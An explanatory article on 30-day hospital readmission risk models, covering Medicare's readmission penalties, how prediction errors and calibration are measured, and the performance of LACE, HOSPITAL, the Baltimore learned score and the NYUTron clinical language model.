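# Hospital readmission risk models and their biases by age, sex and procedure type

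## Why hospitals predict readmission, and how predictions are judged

A hospital readmission risk model estimates how likely a patient who is leaving hospital is to come back soon, usually within 30 days. Hospitals use this estimate, called a risk score, to decide who gets extra help around discharge. Some models are short points tables that a nurse can add up by hand. Others use machine learning to weigh many variables from the patient's record, or the text of clinical notes. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, put the number of published models for 30-day readmission at more than 350. The models' errors can fall unevenly on patients of different ages, sexes and kinds of treatment, and how uneven they look depends partly on the definitions used.

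### What counts as a readmission

A readmission is a new inpatient stay that begins within 30 days of discharge from an earlier stay, called the index admission. Some British studies use 28 days. A planned readmission is one that the hospital had scheduled, such as for the second stage of an operation. Gouveia, Mancinetti and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Transition Care Intervention Targeted to High-Risk Patients to Reduce Readmissions*, classify a non-urgent stay scheduled at least a day ahead as elective and any other return as unplanned. Most models try to predict unplanned returns, since a scheduled return does not suggest that anything went wrong.

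In the United States, the most influential definition of readmission comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Under its *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, CMS counts a return to the same hospital or to any other acute care hospital that the program covers, whatever the main diagnosis. A heart failure patient who is admitted with a broken hip three weeks after going home therefore counts as readmitted. A hospital that checks only its own records will miss patients readmitted elsewhere.

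Definitions also differ on which stays can start a new 30-day window. According to the Quality Reporting Center (2023), a CMS contractor, a stay within 30 days of an index admission may count as a readmission in the CMS measures but does not become an index admission for the same measure. Wang and colleagues, who studied 10.6 million adult discharges in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019, let any stay serve as an index admission. A patient who returns twice within a month adds one readmitted index stay under the CMS rule and two under Wang and colleagues' rule, so patients who return repeatedly count for more under the latter. With this definition, they found unplanned readmission rates of 11.3% in Maryland and 14.3% in Florida.

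Deaths after discharge are a problem for all of these definitions. A patient who dies at home on day five is never readmitted, so a plain readmission count records that discharge as a success. For this reason, Gouveia and colleagues count death within 30 days together with unplanned readmission.

### Why hospitals want fewer readmissions

Each hospital stay exposes a patient to new complications, and a readmission soon after discharge can mean that something went wrong at discharge, such as nobody checking the drug list or booking a follow-up visit. But Gouveia and colleagues cite estimates that only about half of readmissions are potentially preventable and 30% truly preventable. If the lower figure is about right, even a perfect prediction model would mostly identify patients whose readmission no one could have prevented.

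American hospitals also have a financial reason to predict readmission. Since October 2012, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress created in the Affordable Care Act, has cut Medicare payments to hospitals with excess readmissions. It covers four conditions (heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) and two kinds of surgery (coronary artery bypass, and planned hip or knee replacement).

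To set a hospital's readmission penalty, CMS first computes an excess readmission ratio for each disease or procedure, which compares the hospital's readmissions with what an average hospital would have had with similar patients. It then sorts hospitals into five peer groups. The Quality Reporting Center explains that the groups are based on the share of a hospital's Medicare stays that belong to patients who also have full Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. CMS compares each hospital with the median of its group and works out what fraction of the hospital's payments went to excess readmissions. That fraction becomes the penalty, capped at 3%. The cut applies to CMS's base payments for all of the hospital's fee-for-service Medicare stays that year, so a poor record in hip replacement also lowers the payment for treating a stroke.

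For fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, CMS is penalizing 2,334 hospitals for readmissions, or 80%, up from 78% the year before (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*). One reason so many hospitals are penalized is that few do better than average in every category the program measures. In 2017, a hospital incurred a penalty if its readmissions were above average in any one of the six categories, according to the *Mandated report* (2018) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

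The typical penalty is small. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS* reports that 70.1% of hospitals had a cut of less than 1% in fiscal 2026. For 2027, HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), a hospital finance association's digest of the annual payment rule, gives a forecast of 0.48% of payments across the penalized hospitals. At that rate, a hospital with $100 million in base payments would lose about $480,000, compared with $3 million at the 3% cap.

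Several rules have changed recently:

- The 2027 penalties are the first to draw on data about patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. Those patients count toward a hospital's performance, but according to the American Hospital Association, or AHA, CMS did not finalize a proposal to bring payments for them into the calculation of excess readmissions.
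- The measures now use two years of claims. The 2026 penalties used three.
- Sepsis will become the seventh category. Hospitals will get confidential reports for fiscal 2028 and 2029, and the measure will affect payment from fiscal 2030. The period for that first real penalty runs from July 2026 to June 2028, so the sepsis patients whom hospitals are sending home in late 2026 already count.

Maryland's hospitals are exempt from the cuts under a separate agreement with CMS.

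### What a high-risk label sets in motion

A risk score helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Typically a hospital picks a threshold, labels everyone at or above it high-risk, and gives that group extra attention. In the trial protocol by Gouveia and colleagues, for example, a nurse explains the patient's illnesses before discharge, checks the medicines against what the patient was taking before (medication reconciliation), arranges a follow-up appointment and looks for obstacles to the plan at home. The nurse then phones on days 3 and 14. Other programs add home visits. If the score is ready early enough, the team may also keep the patient in hospital a little longer.

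Hospitals don't give this extra care to every patient, mainly because it takes staff time. Gouveia and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 42 trials in which such programs cut readmissions by about 18% in relative terms, but the programs that worked tended to be the most complex and expensive. There is less evidence that using a risk score to choose patients improves results. Gouveia and colleagues describe two earlier trials that directed extra care to high-risk general medical patients, and neither reduced readmissions. In one, the score labelled about 90% of patients high-risk, so it ruled out very few.

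A high risk of readmission also doesn't mean that a patient is likely to benefit from help. A patient with advanced cancer may have a very high risk that no phone call will change, while one at moderate risk may only need someone to notice a duplicated prescription. Readmission scores estimate only the risk, so hospitals that use them to decide whom to help have to assume that patients at higher risk will benefit more.

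### Counting the errors

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients and 150 of them have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. The base rate, or share of patients readmitted, is 15%. Using the risk score and its chosen threshold, the hospital labels 250 patients high-risk. These figures are invented but realistic.

| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 90 (true positives) | 160 (false positives) | 250 |
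| Labelled low-risk | 60 (false negatives) | 690 (true negatives) | 750 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Three rates come out of this table, and each has a different denominator.

- **False negative rate (FNR):** of the patients who came back, the share whom the score had labelled low-risk. Here it is 60 / 150 = 40%. These patients missed the extra help. (Many papers report sensitivity instead, which is 100% minus the FNR.)
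- **False positive rate (FPR):** of the patients who did not come back, the share whom the score had labelled high-risk. Here it is 160 / 850, or about 19%. Specificity is 100% minus this figure.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** of the patients labelled high-risk, the share who came back. Here it is 90 / 250 = 36%. A nurse who phones everyone on the list is calling nearly two people who would have stayed home for each one who returns.

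Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the hospital lowers it until 400 patients are classed as high-risk, the score might catch 120 of the 150. The FNR falls to 20%, but the FPR rises to 33% and the PPV drops to 30%. The nurse must make 150 more calls to reach 30 more of the patients who will return. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a call costs and how much good it does.

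PPV also depends on the base rate. With the original FNR and FPR, the PPV falls from 36% to about 14% in a group where only 5% of patients return, although the score distinguishes patients who return from those who don't just as well. This makes it difficult for researchers to compare groups and judge whether a score is fair.

The overall share of wrong labels, which Wang and colleagues report as 0-1 loss, can be misleading. In the table, the score mislabels 220 patients, or 22%. Labelling nobody high-risk would help no patients, but only 15% of the labels would be wrong.

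All of these counts can also mislead once a hospital starts acting on the score. If a phone call keeps a high-risk patient out of hospital, the data will show a false positive, so an effective program makes the score look less accurate.

### Ranking well and stating risk correctly

The area under the curve (AUC), which some papers call the C-statistic, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, without fixing a threshold. Pairing each of the 150 readmitted patients with each of the 850 others gives 127,500 pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the readmitted patient has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best model that Wang and colleagues tested reached 0.74 in Maryland and 0.68 to 0.70 in Florida, so it put roughly a quarter to a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

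Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and what happens. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them should be readmitted. A model can have a good AUC and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every prediction of a well-calibrated model leaves the order of the patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the model then predicts 75 readmissions where 150 will occur.

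Something similar happens when a model is used in a new place. Wang and colleagues applied a CMS readmission model with its published weights to general medical patients in Florida, and the average predicted risk was 10.3%. When they refitted the weights to half of the Florida data and tested the model on the other half, the average was 16.5%. The published weights apparently understated these patients' risk by more than a third.

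How accurate the predicted risks need to be depends on how they are used. If a hospital has enough nurses to help 100 patients, it can choose the 100 with the highest scores, and only the ranking matters. But if it helps everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, a model that understates risk will leave out people who should qualify. A doctor who tells a patient their predicted risk also needs the number to be accurate.

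Researchers often also report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient is readmitted and 0 if not. Lower is better, and the score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is hard to interpret without a baseline. Wang and colleagues describe one points-based score as the best calibrated of the models they compared, because its Brier scores in Maryland were between 0.16 and 0.19. But a model that gave every patient in Maryland the same 11.3% risk would have a Brier score of about 0.10. Whatever explains the higher Brier scores, they are poor evidence that the points-based score's probabilities are accurate.

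### Ranking patients and comparing hospitals

Hospitals and Medicare use the same statistical methods for different purposes. A hospital ranks its own patients by readmission risk to decide whom to help. Medicare compares hospitals, adjusting for how sick their patients were so that a hospital does not lose money for taking difficult cases.

The excess readmission ratio serves the second purpose. For example, if a hospital discharges 200 heart failure patients, the CMS model might estimate from their ages and illnesses that an average hospital would have 40 readmissions. Adjusting for this hospital's own record raises the estimate to 44, so the ratio is 44 / 40 = 1.10. CMS calls the top number "predicted", which is confusing because it is a smoothed version of what already happened, not a forecast. The smoothing pulls hospitals with few cases toward the average.

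Comparing hospitals and ranking patients call for different variables. HFMA notes that the risk adjustment in the new sepsis measure leaves out complications that arise during the index stay. This makes sense for comparing hospitals, because a hospital that gave its patients infections would otherwise get credit for having sicker patients. But a model for ranking patients should include those complications, since someone who caught an infection on the ward may well need the follow-up call more than someone who didn't.

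Medicare can also wait for insurance claims, sometimes for years, while a score that guides discharge has to be ready before the patient leaves. Researchers sometimes turn a hospital measure into a patient score. Wang and colleagues did this with the CMS hospital-wide readmission measure, which Medicare does not use for the penalties. They first had to remove the part of the model that captures the hospital's own effect.

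## The conventional scores: LACE, HOSPITAL and the Medicare measure

LACE and HOSPITAL, two of the most studied readmission scores, each use only a few variables. Medicare's hospital-wide readmission measure is a much larger statistical model based on insurance claims, and researchers have adapted it to score individual patients. The three were designed to predict somewhat different events, so comparing their accuracy directly can be misleading.

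### LACE

Van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues (2010) built LACE in *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death* by following 4,812 adults who went home from the medical and surgical wards of 11 Ontario hospitals between 2002 and 2006. All of them had consented, owned a telephone, were cognitively intact and did not live in a nursing home. They were fairly healthy for hospital patients, as more than three quarters had none of the serious chronic diseases the researchers counted.

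The outcome was death or unplanned readmission within 30 days, which the researchers established by phoning patients or their contacts. Of the 385 patients (8.0%) who had this outcome, 349 were readmitted and 36 died. LACE therefore predicts a combination of death and readmission, although later papers often describe it as purely a readmission score. It predicted death better in this cohort, with an AUC of 0.79 for death alone and 0.68 for unplanned readmission alone. A hospital that checks LACE against readmissions only should expect an AUC of about 0.68.

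The researchers started with 48 variables describing each patient and stay. On a random half of the patients, they fitted a logistic regression, a model in which each variable multiplies the odds of the outcome, and discarded every variable that failed a strict significance test. Four remained, and their initials form the name LACE. To convert the model into points, the researchers divided each coefficient by the smallest one and rounded. For example, an emergency admission multiplied the odds by 1.84 and each comorbidity point by 1.21. The coefficients are the logarithms of these multipliers, so the first is 3.2 times as large as the second, and an emergency admission earns 3 points.

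| LACE item | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Under 1 day | 0 |
| | 1, 2 or 3 days | 1 per day |
| | 4 to 6 days | 4 |
| | 7 to 13 days | 5 |
| | 14 days or more | 7 |
| Acuity | Emergency admission | 3 |
| Comorbidity (Charlson index) | 0 to 3 | Same as the index |
| | 4 or more | 5 |
| Emergency department visits in the six months before admission | 0 to 3 | 1 per visit |
| | 4 or more | 4 |

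The Charlson index adds up points for chronic diseases. In the version LACE uses, a past heart attack, cerebrovascular disease, peripheral vascular disease and uncomplicated diabetes add 1 point each. Heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), mild liver disease and cancer add 2 each, dementia and connective tissue disease 3 each, HIV and more severe liver disease 4 each, and metastatic cancer 6. High blood pressure and depression add no points.

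LACE scores range from 0 to 19. The expected risk of death or unplanned readmission is 2.0% at 0 points, 5.1% at 5, 12.2% at 10, 26.6% at 15 and 43.7% at 19. Few patients scored above 15, so the estimates for the highest scores depend heavily on the fitted curve.

Van Walraven and colleagues set no threshold for LACE. They recommended it for research and quality assurance, and advised against using it for decisions until someone had validated it on data collected directly from patients. Hospitals use it for decisions anyway, usually with a cut-off of 10 points or more for high risk. *LACE index predicts age-specific unplanned readmissions and mortality after hospital discharge* (Heppleston, Fry and colleagues, 2020) uses this cut-off at an English hospital but calls it arbitrary. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022)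 describes the evidence for it as mixed.

A LACE threshold of 10 missed most of the patients who were readmitted in a Singapore study, but about a third of them in an English one. *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients* covers 127,550 patients in Singapore, of whom 16% scored 10 or more. Of these, 18.4% had an unplanned readmission, against 4.9% of the rest, which gives an FNR of about 59% and an FPR of about 14%. Among the 32,270 patients that Heppleston and colleagues studied in England, 29% scored 10 or more, and the same calculation gives an FNR of about 34% and an FPR of about 25%. LACE scores rise steeply with age, so the mix of patients on the wards affects how many reach the threshold. According to Gouveia and colleagues, LACE was also the score used in the trial mentioned earlier that labelled about 90% of its patients high-risk.

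The risk associated with a LACE score of 10 also varies between sources. *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies*, a 2025 review, reports a 30-day readmission rate above 25% for patients who score 10 or more. In the Ontario table, the expected risk first exceeds 25% at 15 points.

### HOSPITAL

In *Potentially avoidable 30-day hospital readmissions in medical patients*, Donzé, Aujesky and colleagues (2013) set out to build a score that hospitals could calculate before discharge to predict readmissions they might prevent. They used 10,731 discharges from the medical services of an academic hospital in Boston between July 2009 and June 2010, two thirds to build the score and a third to test it. Patients returned within 30 days after 2,398 of these discharges, but the score was designed to predict only the 879 returns that an algorithm called SQLape classed as potentially avoidable.

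SQLape uses diagnosis codes and administrative data. According to *International Validity of the "HOSPITAL" Score to Predict 30-day Potentially Avoidable Readmissions* (Donzé, Williams and colleagues, 2016), it excludes foreseeable returns, such as those for chemotherapy or childbirth, and returns involving an organ system with no known problem during the index stay. It counts complications of treatment, such as a catheter infection or a drug reaction, as potentially avoidable. The heart failure patient who breaks a hip three weeks after going home counts as readmitted under Medicare's rules but probably would not count here. That exclusion seems wrong if a newly prescribed blood pressure drug caused the fall, but the codes may not show the connection. Donzé and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm misses some preventable readmissions and includes some unpreventable ones.

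The 2013 study counted returns to three hospitals in the same network. The 2016 study counted only returns to the same medical center and did not count deaths at home. LACE and HOSPITAL therefore differ in the outcomes they predict as well as in their methods.

The table lists the points as of 2016 beside a later version from *Simplification of the HOSPITAL score for predicting 30-day readmissions* (2017).

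| Item | HOSPITAL | Simplified HOSPITAL |
|---|---|---|
| Hemoglobin at discharge below 12 g/dL | 1 | 1 |
| Discharge from an oncology service | 2 | 2 (or any active cancer diagnosis) |
| Sodium at discharge below 135 mmol/L | 1 | 1 |
| Any coded procedure during the stay | 1 | Dropped |
| Index admission type: urgent or emergency | 1 | 1 |
| Admissions in the previous 12 months: 0–1 / 2–5 / more than 5 | 0 / 2 / 5 | 0 / 2 / 5 |
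| Length of stay of 5 days or more | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum | 13 | 12 |

On the full score, 0 to 4 points is low risk, 5 or 6 is intermediate, and 7 or more is high. In the 2013 study, these groups had risks of roughly 5%, 10% and 20%. The simplified version has a single threshold of 5 because clinicians may not know what to do with an intermediate group. Users have changed that threshold too. In their trial, Gouveia and colleagues enroll patients with 4 or more points and classify those with 6 or more as a separate, higher-risk group.

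The HOSPITAL score's item for earlier admissions has changed since 2013. In the original table, as Medical Algorithms reproduces it, one admission in the past year scored 2 points. It now scores 0, because two of the nine hospitals in the 2016 study had no patients on record with zero earlier admissions. Perhaps those hospitals counted the index stay. Anyone comparing published results needs to know which table the researchers used.

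The procedure item was the weakest in the score. It covers CT scans, transfusions and endoscopies as well as operations, so about three quarters of the medical patients in the 2016 study had at least one procedure. *Augmenting the Hospital Score with social risk factors to improve prediction* reports that the electronic record at Vanderbilt University Medical Center flagged a procedure for every patient in a heart attack group, so the researchers had to leave the item out.

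Neither LACE nor HOSPITAL includes age or sex. Van Walraven and colleagues tested both variables for LACE but kept neither. In the LACE data, patients who died or were readmitted were 64.7 years old on average, compared with 61.0 for the rest, and 53.8% of them were women, compared with 52.5%. In the 2016 HOSPITAL data, mean age differed by only half a year between patients with and without a potentially avoidable readmission. A score that omits age can still reflect it through chronic diseases and long stays, which both become more common as people get older.

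### One patient under both scores

A hypothetical patient with uncomplicated diabetes and COPD is admitted as an emergency, has an operation and goes home after five days. The patient visited an emergency department once, four months earlier, and has had no other admission in the past year. Hemoglobin and sodium are normal at discharge.

| | LACE | HOSPITAL |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day stay | 4 | 2 |
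| Emergency admission | 3 | 1 |
| Operation | No item | 1 |
| Diabetes (1) and COPD (2) | 3 | No item |
| One earlier emergency department visit | 1 | No item |
| No earlier admissions | No item | 0 |
| Normal hemoglobin and sodium | No item | 0 |
| Not on an oncology service | No item | 0 |
| Total | 11 of 19 | 4 of 13 |
| Usual label | High-risk | Low-risk |

The two scores classify the patient differently because LACE adds a combined 4 points for the chronic diseases and the emergency visit, which HOSPITAL does not count. Without those points, the LACE total would be 7, and the patient would be below the threshold on both scores.

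The two risk estimates may still both be right. A LACE score of 11 means a 14.4% risk of dying or having an unplanned readmission to any hospital. In the 2016 study, 5.8% of discharges in the low HOSPITAL band led to a potentially avoidable readmission to the same center, a much narrower outcome. But the two scores conflict on whether the nurse planning this discharge should book the extra phone calls.

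Small changes to the case can change the scores and risk categories. If the second disease is high blood pressure instead of COPD, LACE falls to 9 and the patient is no longer high-risk. Going home a day earlier cuts HOSPITAL from 4 to 2 but leaves LACE at 11, because LACE gives stays of four, five and six days the same points. If the patient has a hemoglobin of 11 after the operation, HOSPITAL rises to 5, and two admissions in the past year would then raise it to 7, which is high-risk. HOSPITAL may also be unsuitable for this patient because its developers studied medical patients and warn that it may not apply to surgical ones.

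### The Medicare measure, ACG and HATRIX

The Medicare hospital-wide measure uses a patient's age and more than 100 variables for medical conditions. CMS sorts hospital stays into five cohorts (surgery and gynecology, cardiorespiratory, cardiovascular, neurology and general medicine) and fits the model separately in each. Diabetes, for instance, can carry one weight after a stroke and a different one after an operation. Within a cohort, the model has this form:

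log-odds of readmission = hospital effect + sum of (weight × patient variable)

The hospital effect captures whatever makes readmission more or less likely at a hospital after accounting for patients' ages and illnesses, and it is the same for every patient in the cohort at that hospital. Wang, Weiner and colleagues dropped it to score individual patients. This cannot change how patients within one hospital and cohort rank by risk, but it can worsen calibration. At a hospital with high readmission rates, a model without the hospital effect will tend to understate each patient's risk.

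The measure also comes from an older population than the one on most wards. MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS Measure #479* describes the version for clinician groups, which covers people aged 65 or over in traditional Medicare. Using such a model for a 30-year-old means extrapolating well outside that age range.

Insurance claims contain diagnoses but little about how ill someone was on arrival. CMS therefore has a hybrid version of the measure, for which hospitals also submit 6 vital signs and 7 laboratory results from their electronic records, according to the eCQI Resource Center's *2026 Public Reporting Key Dates and Resources*. The eCQI Resource Center specifies the first values from each stay, whereas HOSPITAL uses the last hemoglobin and sodium before discharge. First values suit a comparison of hospitals because they mostly predate the hospital's own care. In August 2026 the Quality Reporting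 Center (2026) announced corrections to hospitals' reports for the hybrid measure, some of which concerned how the reports used the linked clinical data. The corrections did not change the published results.

Outside researchers have studied Johns Hopkins ACG and HATRIX less as readmission scores. Wang, Landers and colleagues describe both as logistic regressions on clinical characteristics and past use of health care, like LACE and HOSPITAL. ACG, a commercial system, is one of the most widely used for adjusting for how sick patients are. Its developers built it on insurance claims, but many hospitals feed it data from electronic records. This can cause problems because records show every prescription a doctor writes, while claims show only those the patient collects. HATRIX predicts all readmissions, including planned ones. Its developers validated it repeatedly over two and a half years,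 so there is some evidence of how well it performs over time, which is rare for these models.

### How the scores perform elsewhere

External tests of LACE and HOSPITAL mostly give AUCs around 0.7. In *Assess the Performance and Cost-Effectiveness of LACE and HOSPITAL Re-Admission Prediction Models*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 earlier studies and found AUCs of 0.55 to 0.82 for LACE and 0.60 to 0.77 for HOSPITAL. This performance is modest, but the alternative on many wards is a clinician's judgment. *Simplification of the HOSPITAL score for predicting 30-day readmissions* cites AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58 for predictions by doctors and nurses, which is barely better than chance.

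The original paper contains the largest test of LACE. Van Walraven and colleagues applied it to the records of one million people discharged from Ontario hospitals between 2004 and 2008 and got an AUC of 0.684. Observed risk was slightly higher than expected risk at most scores, with a median gap of 1.6 percentage points. This is good calibration, but the patients came from the same province as those used to develop the score. The Singapore study reports an AUC of 0.70, which Donzé and colleagues cite as an external validation of LACE. But that figure comes from a regression that also included age, sex, ethnicity, intensive care and ward class, so LACE alone probably did worse.

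HOSPITAL has been tested more broadly. In the 2016 study, Donzé and colleagues applied it to 117,065 discharges from nine hospitals in the United States, Canada, Israel and Switzerland, seven of them university hospitals. The AUC was 0.72 overall, 0.78 in Canada, 0.72 in the United States and 0.68 in both Israel and Switzerland.

The HOSPITAL score still misses many potentially avoidable readmissions. The high-risk band held 14% of discharges, and 22.8% of those, about 3,700, led to a potentially avoidable readmission. The low-risk band accounted for more, about 4,200, because it held more than four times as many discharges. A hospital that helped only patients with 7 points or more would have an FNR of about 67% for potentially avoidable readmissions. The simplified score, with its threshold of 5, lowers the FNR to about 47% but labels 30% of discharges high-risk.

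The simplified version, which has one fewer item, had a slightly lower AUC of 0.69 on the same discharges. Its AUC for any readmission, avoidable or not, was 0.76, probably because planned returns, such as those for chemotherapy, are easy to predict from a cancer diagnosis and several earlier stays.

Claims of excellent calibration for HOSPITAL deserve some caution. For the simplified version, the researchers fitted a regression to the validation data and then compared its predictions with the same data. The predicted and observed rates matched to the decimal, but that procedure almost guarantees a close match. A fairer test is to hold the risks from the 2013 study fixed. Those were roughly 5%, 10% and 20% for the original bands, and the observed rates in the 2016 study were 5.8%, 11.9% and 22.8%, so the old figures were a little low but still usable. The Brier score of 0.08 is only slightly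 better than the score of about 0.09 from giving everyone the average risk.

Direct comparisons tend to favor HOSPITAL over LACE. Donzé and colleagues, who developed HOSPITAL, cite a Danish study of nearly 20,000 medical patients in which it performed significantly better. Su and colleagues found AUCs of 0.69 for HOSPITAL and 0.60 for LACE among home care patients in Taipei, but the study had only 22 readmissions, so the confidence intervals overlap widely. They also write that both scores cut readmissions by about 40%, but that figure comes from a simulation that assumed extra care would prevent half of the readmissions it targeted, so it isn't evidence that either score helps real patients.

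### Why past hospital use predicts so much

Earlier admissions can contribute 5 of HOSPITAL's 13 points, more than any other item. The counts in the 2016 and 2017 papers show why. Potentially avoidable readmissions followed 6% of discharges where the patient had at most one admission in the past year, 15% where there had been two to five, and 31% where there had been more than five. The other items separate patients much less well:

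| Item | Readmission rate with the item | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more admissions in the past year | 18% | 6% |
| Low sodium | 13% | 9% |
| Low hemoglobin | 12% | 7% |
| Stay of five days or more | 12% | 8% |
| Cancer | 12% | 9% |
| Urgent or emergency admission | 11% | 7% |
| Any procedure | 10% | 9% |

LACE captures the same signal by counting emergency visits. In the Ontario cohort, 54% of the patients who died or were readmitted had been to an emergency department in the previous six months, compared with 35% of the others. Earlier admissions were also more common in the first group (47% compared with 31%), but they were dropped from the final model, presumably because they carried much the same information as emergency visits.

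Past hospital use predicts readmission well because it reflects many things that a short score does not measure. Someone with four admissions in a year may have severe heart failure, trouble managing a dozen drugs, nobody at home to help, or a local doctor who readily sends patients to hospital. Most of those circumstances will remain after the next discharge. Past use is also almost an earlier measurement of the outcome itself. Because these studies count discharges instead of people, a patient who is often readmitted appears many times in the data, each time with a long history and often with another readmission afterwards.

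Mistakes in counting earlier admissions can make the item look even stronger. *The HOSPITAL score as a predictor of 30 day readmission* (Robinson, 2016) tested the score on 931 discharges at a hospital in Illinois and reported an AUC of 0.77. All 109 readmitted patients there had two or more admissions in the past year. In the international data, 43% of patients with a potentially avoidable readmission had at most one, so zero in Illinois is hard to believe. The most likely explanation is that the count included the index stay and the readmission itself. If so, the score included part of the outcome it was meant to predict, and the AUC of 0.77 is too high.

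Relying on past hospital use disadvantages patients with little of it on record. Wang, Landers and colleagues point out that people with unstable housing or no insurance often receive care at several institutions, and a hospital may be unable to assemble their history from the others. Patients who are new to hospital have a similar problem. Under the 2016 table, a patient with at most one earlier admission who is not on an oncology service can score at most 6 points: 1 each for hemoglobin, sodium, a procedure and an urgent admission, and 2 for a long stay. HOSPITAL therefore cannot label such a patient high-risk, however ill they are.

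## Learned models compared with the conventional scores

Learned models usually rank patients somewhat better than LACE and HOSPITAL. In comparisons on the same patients, the gain in AUC ranges from zero to about 0.12. It is largest when researchers compare a model trained at the hospital being studied with a points-based score developed elsewhere.

### More variables, interactions and local training

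A learned model can use many more variables than a score that a nurse adds up by hand, because it takes them straight from the electronic record. Morgan, Bame and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Machine Learning vs Standard Prediction Rules for Predicting Hospital Readmissions*, tested a learned model called the Baltimore score. Its developers started with more than 8,000 possible variables and kept 382, including the hospital and the department.

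A points table also gives an item the same weight regardless of the patient's other characteristics. Under LACE, an emergency admission adds 3 points for both a 25-year-old with appendicitis and an 85-year-old with heart failure. Many learned models can weigh the emergency admission differently for these two patients, which statisticians call an interaction. Gradient-boosted trees, a common method in the studies below, do this with a long series of small decision trees. One tree might split patients by their number of earlier admissions, then split only those with frequent admissions by kidney function. Each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones, and the prediction combines them all. XGBoost is a widely used program for fitting such trees.

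A hospital can train a learned model on its own past patients. The model then reflects local habits, such as how doctors code diagnoses and how readily they admit people. The Maryland hospitals that use the Baltimore score update it every month and retrain it every year. However, local training requires data on many past discharges, and the resulting model may not work elsewhere. Simple models can also be trained locally, for example by refitting the weights of the four LACE items to a hospital's own data. Few studies compare a learned model with a locally refitted simple one, so it is often unclear whether the learned model did better because it was complex or because it was local.

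### The Baltimore score in three hospitals

Morgan and colleagues compared the Baltimore score with the conventional scores at an academic center, a suburban community hospital and an urban safety-net hospital that mostly treats poor patients. The developers had trained the score on two years of data from these hospitals, and the test covered the following four months. The outcome was unplanned readmission to any hospital in the region. The main analysis used only each patient's first discharge. It included 10,732 patients, of whom 1,422 (13.3%) were readmitted.

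At discharge, the AUC was 0.63 for HOSPITAL, 0.66 for a modified LACE and 0.78 for the Baltimore score. LACE performed better than HOSPITAL here, contrary to most direct comparisons. The Baltimore score had already reached 0.72 by 48 hours after admission, higher than either of the other scores at discharge. An early score gives the team more time to plan the discharge.

The study also reports how many patients each score labelled high-risk, which, unlike the AUC, indicates how many patients a nurse would have to call.

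| Score and threshold | Patients labelled high-risk | Readmitted patients caught |
|---|---|---|
| Modified LACE, 10 or more | 34.4% | 54.7% |
| Baltimore score, set to catch the same share | 23.6% | 54.7% |
| HOSPITAL, 5 or more | 25.1% | 40.2% |
| Baltimore score, set to catch the same share | 16.2% | 40.2% |
| HOSPITAL, 7 or more | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| Baltimore score, top 5% | 5.0% | 16.4% |

In the last two rows, each score labels the same number of patients high-risk, about 537. Of the 1,422 patients who return, HOSPITAL flags about 159 and the Baltimore score about 233. The PPV rises from roughly 30% with HOSPITAL to 43% with the Baltimore score, so more of the nurse's calls go to patients who will return. The FNR falls only from 89% to 84%, because a list this short misses most readmissions whichever score produces it.

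The other rows hold the number of patients caught constant. Replacing LACE with the Baltimore score would cut the list from about 3,690 patients to 2,530. Morgan and colleagues report reductions of 25.5% to 54.9% in the number of patients to contact, but the upper figure is a mistake. It comes from dividing the drop from 25.1% to 16.2% of patients by the smaller number instead of the larger one, which would give 35%. The largest reduction calculated with the study's own formula is 50.4%, against a commercial score that only the suburban hospital used.

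Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the Baltimore score because it was trained at the hospitals where it was tested, while LACE and HOSPITAL kept their published weights. The study didn't include a locally refitted LACE, so it can't show how much of the 0.12 gain came from the Baltimore score's 382 variables. The Baltimore score also only ranks patients. It can identify the top 5%, but it doesn't give a probability that a doctor could quote to a patient, and the researchers couldn't test its calibration.

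### NYUTron and the discharge note

Much of a hospital's information about a patient is in free text. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents NYUTron, a language model that predicts readmission from the discharge note alone. It has 109 million parameters, or adjustable weights, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Unlike a chatbot, it outputs a probability instead of text.

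The researchers first pretrained NYUTron on 7.25 million notes (4.1 billion words) on 387,144 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They hid 15% of the words or word fragments and trained the model to fill them in, which requires no labels. This took three weeks on 24 high-end processors. They then fine-tuned the model on discharge notes, each labeled for whether the patient had a new admission note within 30 days. They held back some of the 506,740 labeled notes for testing. NYUTron could process only 512 words or word fragments per note, so the researchers cut off the rest. The average discharge note had about 960 words, so the model's predictions used at most about half of a typical note.

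NYUTron's AUC was 0.841 on a random sample of notes from the same years as its training data, but 0.802 on discharges from June to December 2021, after the training period. The median on these later discharges over five training runs was 0.799. The later results are a better guide to how the model would perform in a hospital, because hospitals use a model on patients who come after its training data. The random sample was probably also too easy, because some patients had several notes, which could end up in both the training and test sets, and most of the notes had been part of the pretraining text.

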